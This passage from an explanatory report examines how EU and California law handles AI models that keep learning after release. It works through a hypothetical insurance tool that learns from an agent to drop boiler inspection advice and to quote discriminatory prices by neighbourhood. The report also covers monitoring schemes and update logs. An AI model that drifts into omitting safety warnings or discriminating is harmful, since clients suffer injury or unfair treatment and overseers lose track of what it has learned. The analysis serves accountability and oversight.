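Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by proving that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. The European Union removes this defence for defects in software that the manufacturer still controls, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. The recitals specifically mention defects caused by machine-learning algorithms. If the software company can still update the tool, it is liable for what the tool learned from the agent. The agent's part does not reduce what the company owes the client, although national law may let the company recover some of the money from the agent.

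The client may also be able to sue the developer, because its model is a component of the tool. She would have to show that the model itself was defective and made the tool defective. The developer could reply that the fault lay in how the software company designed the tool. If both are liable, she can claim the full amount from either, and they can divide it between themselves.

One remaining defence, which could matter a great deal for learned behaviour, allows a company to avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the company's own ignorance is no excuse. The relevant time includes the whole period in which the company controls the product, so this defence should become harder to use as methods for testing learned behaviour improve.

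### When a user counts as a manufacturer

In the European Union, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is treated as its manufacturer. The agent probably does not meet this test. The software company designed the tool to learn from him, so it arguably consented to the changes, and it can still update the tool. The answer would be different if he copied the model to his own computer, retrained it to omit the inspections and sold it to other agents.

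Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk.

Learning can count as a substantial modification. Under the recitals, the changed product is then treated as reaching the market on the day of the change, which restarts the usual ten-year limit on claims. If the company sold the tool in 2027 and learning substantially modified it in 2030, an injured client could have until 2040 to sue instead of 2037. When learning is gradual, there may be no obvious date on which the change became substantial, so a court would need records to choose one.

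Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update after the starting date may also bring older products under the new law. The directive's recitals suggest that an ordinary update should not do this, because only a substantial modification makes what is essentially a new product.

### Proving what the system learned

The injured client has no access to the tool's training records. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the software company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the tool was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult for technical reasons and the client shows that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of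 these presumptions.

Missing records can also help a client seeking compensation because, according to the European Union, a court should presume that a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. Where no law requires logs, a company might prefer not to keep records that could count against it. A legal duty to log updates would therefore affect compensation as well as investigation.

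### The state of national laws

The Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the original wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Member states had to put the rules into national law by 9 December. Until a state does so, an injured person there generally cannot use the Directive itself to sue a private company.

About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished writing the new EU Product Liability Directive into national law. Another 12 states had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)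 reported that Ireland had still not published a draft, although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline.

The national laws will also differ, although the Directive allows little variation. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the test for presuming a defect, which makes it easier for claimants to meet. German courts can order third parties, including suppliers, to disclose evidence. If the client sued only the software company in Germany, the court could also seek records from the developer. The developer could still refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its failure to disclose evidence would not create a presumption against the software company.

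The United Kingdom has not adopted the Directive. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) describes a Law Commission proposal to treat software and AI systems as products in the UK as well. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to report late that year.

### EU rules for general-purpose models

Liability law usually applies after somebody has suffered harm. The EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as documenting each model. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", have further duties, including risk assessment. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

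The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A new provider's duties cover only the modification, unless the model has systemic risk.

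Suppose training the developer's model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the limit for a modification is 10²⁵. The software company's retraining took 10²² operations, a thousandth of the limit. If learning from all the company's customers used another 10²⁰ operations a day, and all of it counted as one modification, the total would reach the limit in about 270 years. Neither the software company nor the agent would become the provider of a general-purpose model. If the tool sets prices for life or health insurance, however, the software company will also have to follow the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems from December 2027.

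Under the guidelines, a developer's own later training is part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that let its model learn from use would therefore keep its existing duties, however small each update was.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can meet those duties. Developers that have signed its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. They must update the report if they have reason to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because the model's capabilities or tendencies have materially changed. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish reassessing the model before releasing the changed version. They must generally update the report on their most capable model at least every six months, even without such a change.

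It is unclear how these rules fit a model that learns every few hours. The developer chose to turn on learning but did not choose each resulting change. If every small update needed a full assessment before release, continuous learning would be impossible. If no update needed one, the developer might not notice a gradual change until the next six-monthly review. A sensible reading of the rules would require the developer to assess the learning process in advance and set the kind of drift limit that Barez suggests.

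### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, in which they explain how they decide when a modification is substantial.

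SB 53 therefore has no equivalent of the one-third rule. Developers choose their own definition of a substantial modification. This could suit continual learning, because a developer might define it by a change in the model's behaviour, such as a fall in its refusal rate. But a narrow definition would allow a great deal of learning without requiring a new report.

| Rule | When it applies to a changed model | Likely result for the agent's version |
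|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect causes a type of damage that the Directive covers | Covers the carbon monoxide injury but not the higher price |
| EU guidelines of July 2025 | The modification uses more than a third of the original training compute | Neither the software company nor the agent becomes a provider |
| EU Code of Practice | The safety case for a model with systemic risk may no longer hold | Probably no new report |
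| SB 53 | The developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model | Probably no new report |

The Code and SB 53 would probably not cover discrimination in one agent's prices, mainly because they address much larger harms. The Code concentrates on risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and SB 53 on catastrophes involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

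### Abilities that compute thresholds miss

Regulators use training compute to identify powerful models because developers can calculate it before release. Wilf-Townsend argues that training compute would become a less reliable guide if models gained abilities from their users. There could also be at least as many different models as users, which he thinks might end regulation based on models.

Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model, and describe three sources that already matter. A system can use more computing power for each answer, work with better surrounding software, or have access to restricted data or equipment that the model's developer lacked. For example, one method of combining repeated attempts let a model with only 4 billion weights perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

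In research from 2023, specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. With a gain of that size, a model trained with 10²³ operations could do certain tasks as well as one trained with 10²⁶, which is California's threshold, even though the first model's official compute figure would hardly change.

This is good evidence that training compute doesn't capture some abilities, but none of it comes from continual learning, which Goemans and colleagues treat as a possible future source of gains. Direct tests of learning from experience have so far found smaller gains, such as those on Continual Learning Bench.

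Critics can also point out that the base model still limits what any addition can achieve. Many of the best-known successes used leading models. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model debugging tools and found a previously unknown security flaw. A compute threshold would therefore still identify most of the developers that need supervision. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for models remain useful and want to add others.

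In the insurance example, the threshold covers the developer, whose base model is already well above 10²⁵ operations. It doesn't detect the discrimination, but no measure of ability would, because quoting unfair prices takes no more skill than quoting fair ones. The stronger objection is that a model below every threshold could gradually acquire dangerous knowledge in a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory. Thresholds are a simple way to decide which models to examine first, but for a model that learns, regulators would also need to test what it can do after months of use.

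### Update logs

Logging what a model learns in use, as Barez proposes, would help a court divide responsibility. In the boiler case, the court could use the log to check whether the tool stopped mentioning inspections after the software company's retraining or after the agent's corrections. But insurance conversations contain details of clients' health, homes and finances, and keeping them for ten years would create a serious privacy risk.

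A company could reduce the risk by keeping a short permanent record of each update, with its date, the sessions it used and test scores before and after. It could encrypt the sessions themselves and delete them sooner. An investigator could then identify when the tool changed, though perhaps not which conversation caused it.

Matheson recommends the cheaper step of establishing who can change each safety-critical part of a product, who reviews its performance and who decides on repairs. The three parties in the insurance example could settle this in their contracts. These contracts could not limit the injured client's rights under the Directive, but they would make it harder for each company to assume that the other was checking the tool.

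### The privacy cost of monitoring

If each user has a separate version, regulators may want to examine each one. Wilf-Townsend warns that such monitoring could seriously affect privacy. Looking for racial discrimination in the agent's files would require knowing or guessing his clients' race, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The software company could instead send each version pairs of invented applications that differ only in the neighbourhood. This would catch the unfair quotes without exposing any client's file, but it works only for problems the company already knows to look for.

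Rare and dangerous misuse is harder to find without reading real conversations. Goemans and colleagues discuss having cloud providers monitor conversations automatically and keep records only when a very precise filter detects a particular kind of misuse. Suppose ten out of 10 million daily conversations involve such misuse, and the filter catches nine. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 innocent people's conversations every day to find those nine.

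Combining signals would reduce the number of harmless conversations that reviewers read. Suppose they read a flagged conversation only if the user also shows an unusual surge in computing, which happens in 1% of the harmless cases and six of the nine harmful ones. They would then read about 100 harmless conversations a day but miss three more harmful ones. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable, even with techniques that protect privacy. Monitoring a version that runs on a user's own computer would also be difficult.

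### Duties on organisations and users

A regulator can supervise the company instead of each version of its model. This approach, called entity governance, covers matters such as the company's safety staff, internal reporting and procedures for approving changes. It intrudes less on users' privacy, and the company's duties continue however often the model changes. Goemans and colleagues warn that it can become a formality, favour established companies that can afford the paperwork, and fail where responsibility is spread across many organisations.

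Wilf-Townsend adds that rules about a company's conduct during development may achieve less if important changes happen after release. A regulator could also set rules for how the company lets its models change. For example, it could require the software company to prevent the tool from learning different prices for different neighbourhoods. That requirement might also keep the tool from learning about a real local risk, such as flooding.

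One reason to place duties on software companies is that they know how their customers use the model. But there are many such companies, and most do not make a model more dangerous. Goemans and colleagues would therefore focus mainly on companies whose additions greatly increase the model's abilities, and would have model developers give these companies detailed information about the tests already done. That rule would probably not cover the insurance company, so discrimination law and insurance regulation would have to apply to its tool.

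Users should only have duties they can realistically carry out. The agent could report strange quotes, install safety updates and avoid deliberately training the tool to discriminate, but he could not audit its weights. If he were liable for everything it learned, he might stop using it or buy one that does not learn. European Union law already lets courts reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, for example by carelessly failing to install an update that would have prevented the damage. That rule would not reduce compensation for the client with the boiler, because she had no control over the agent's software.
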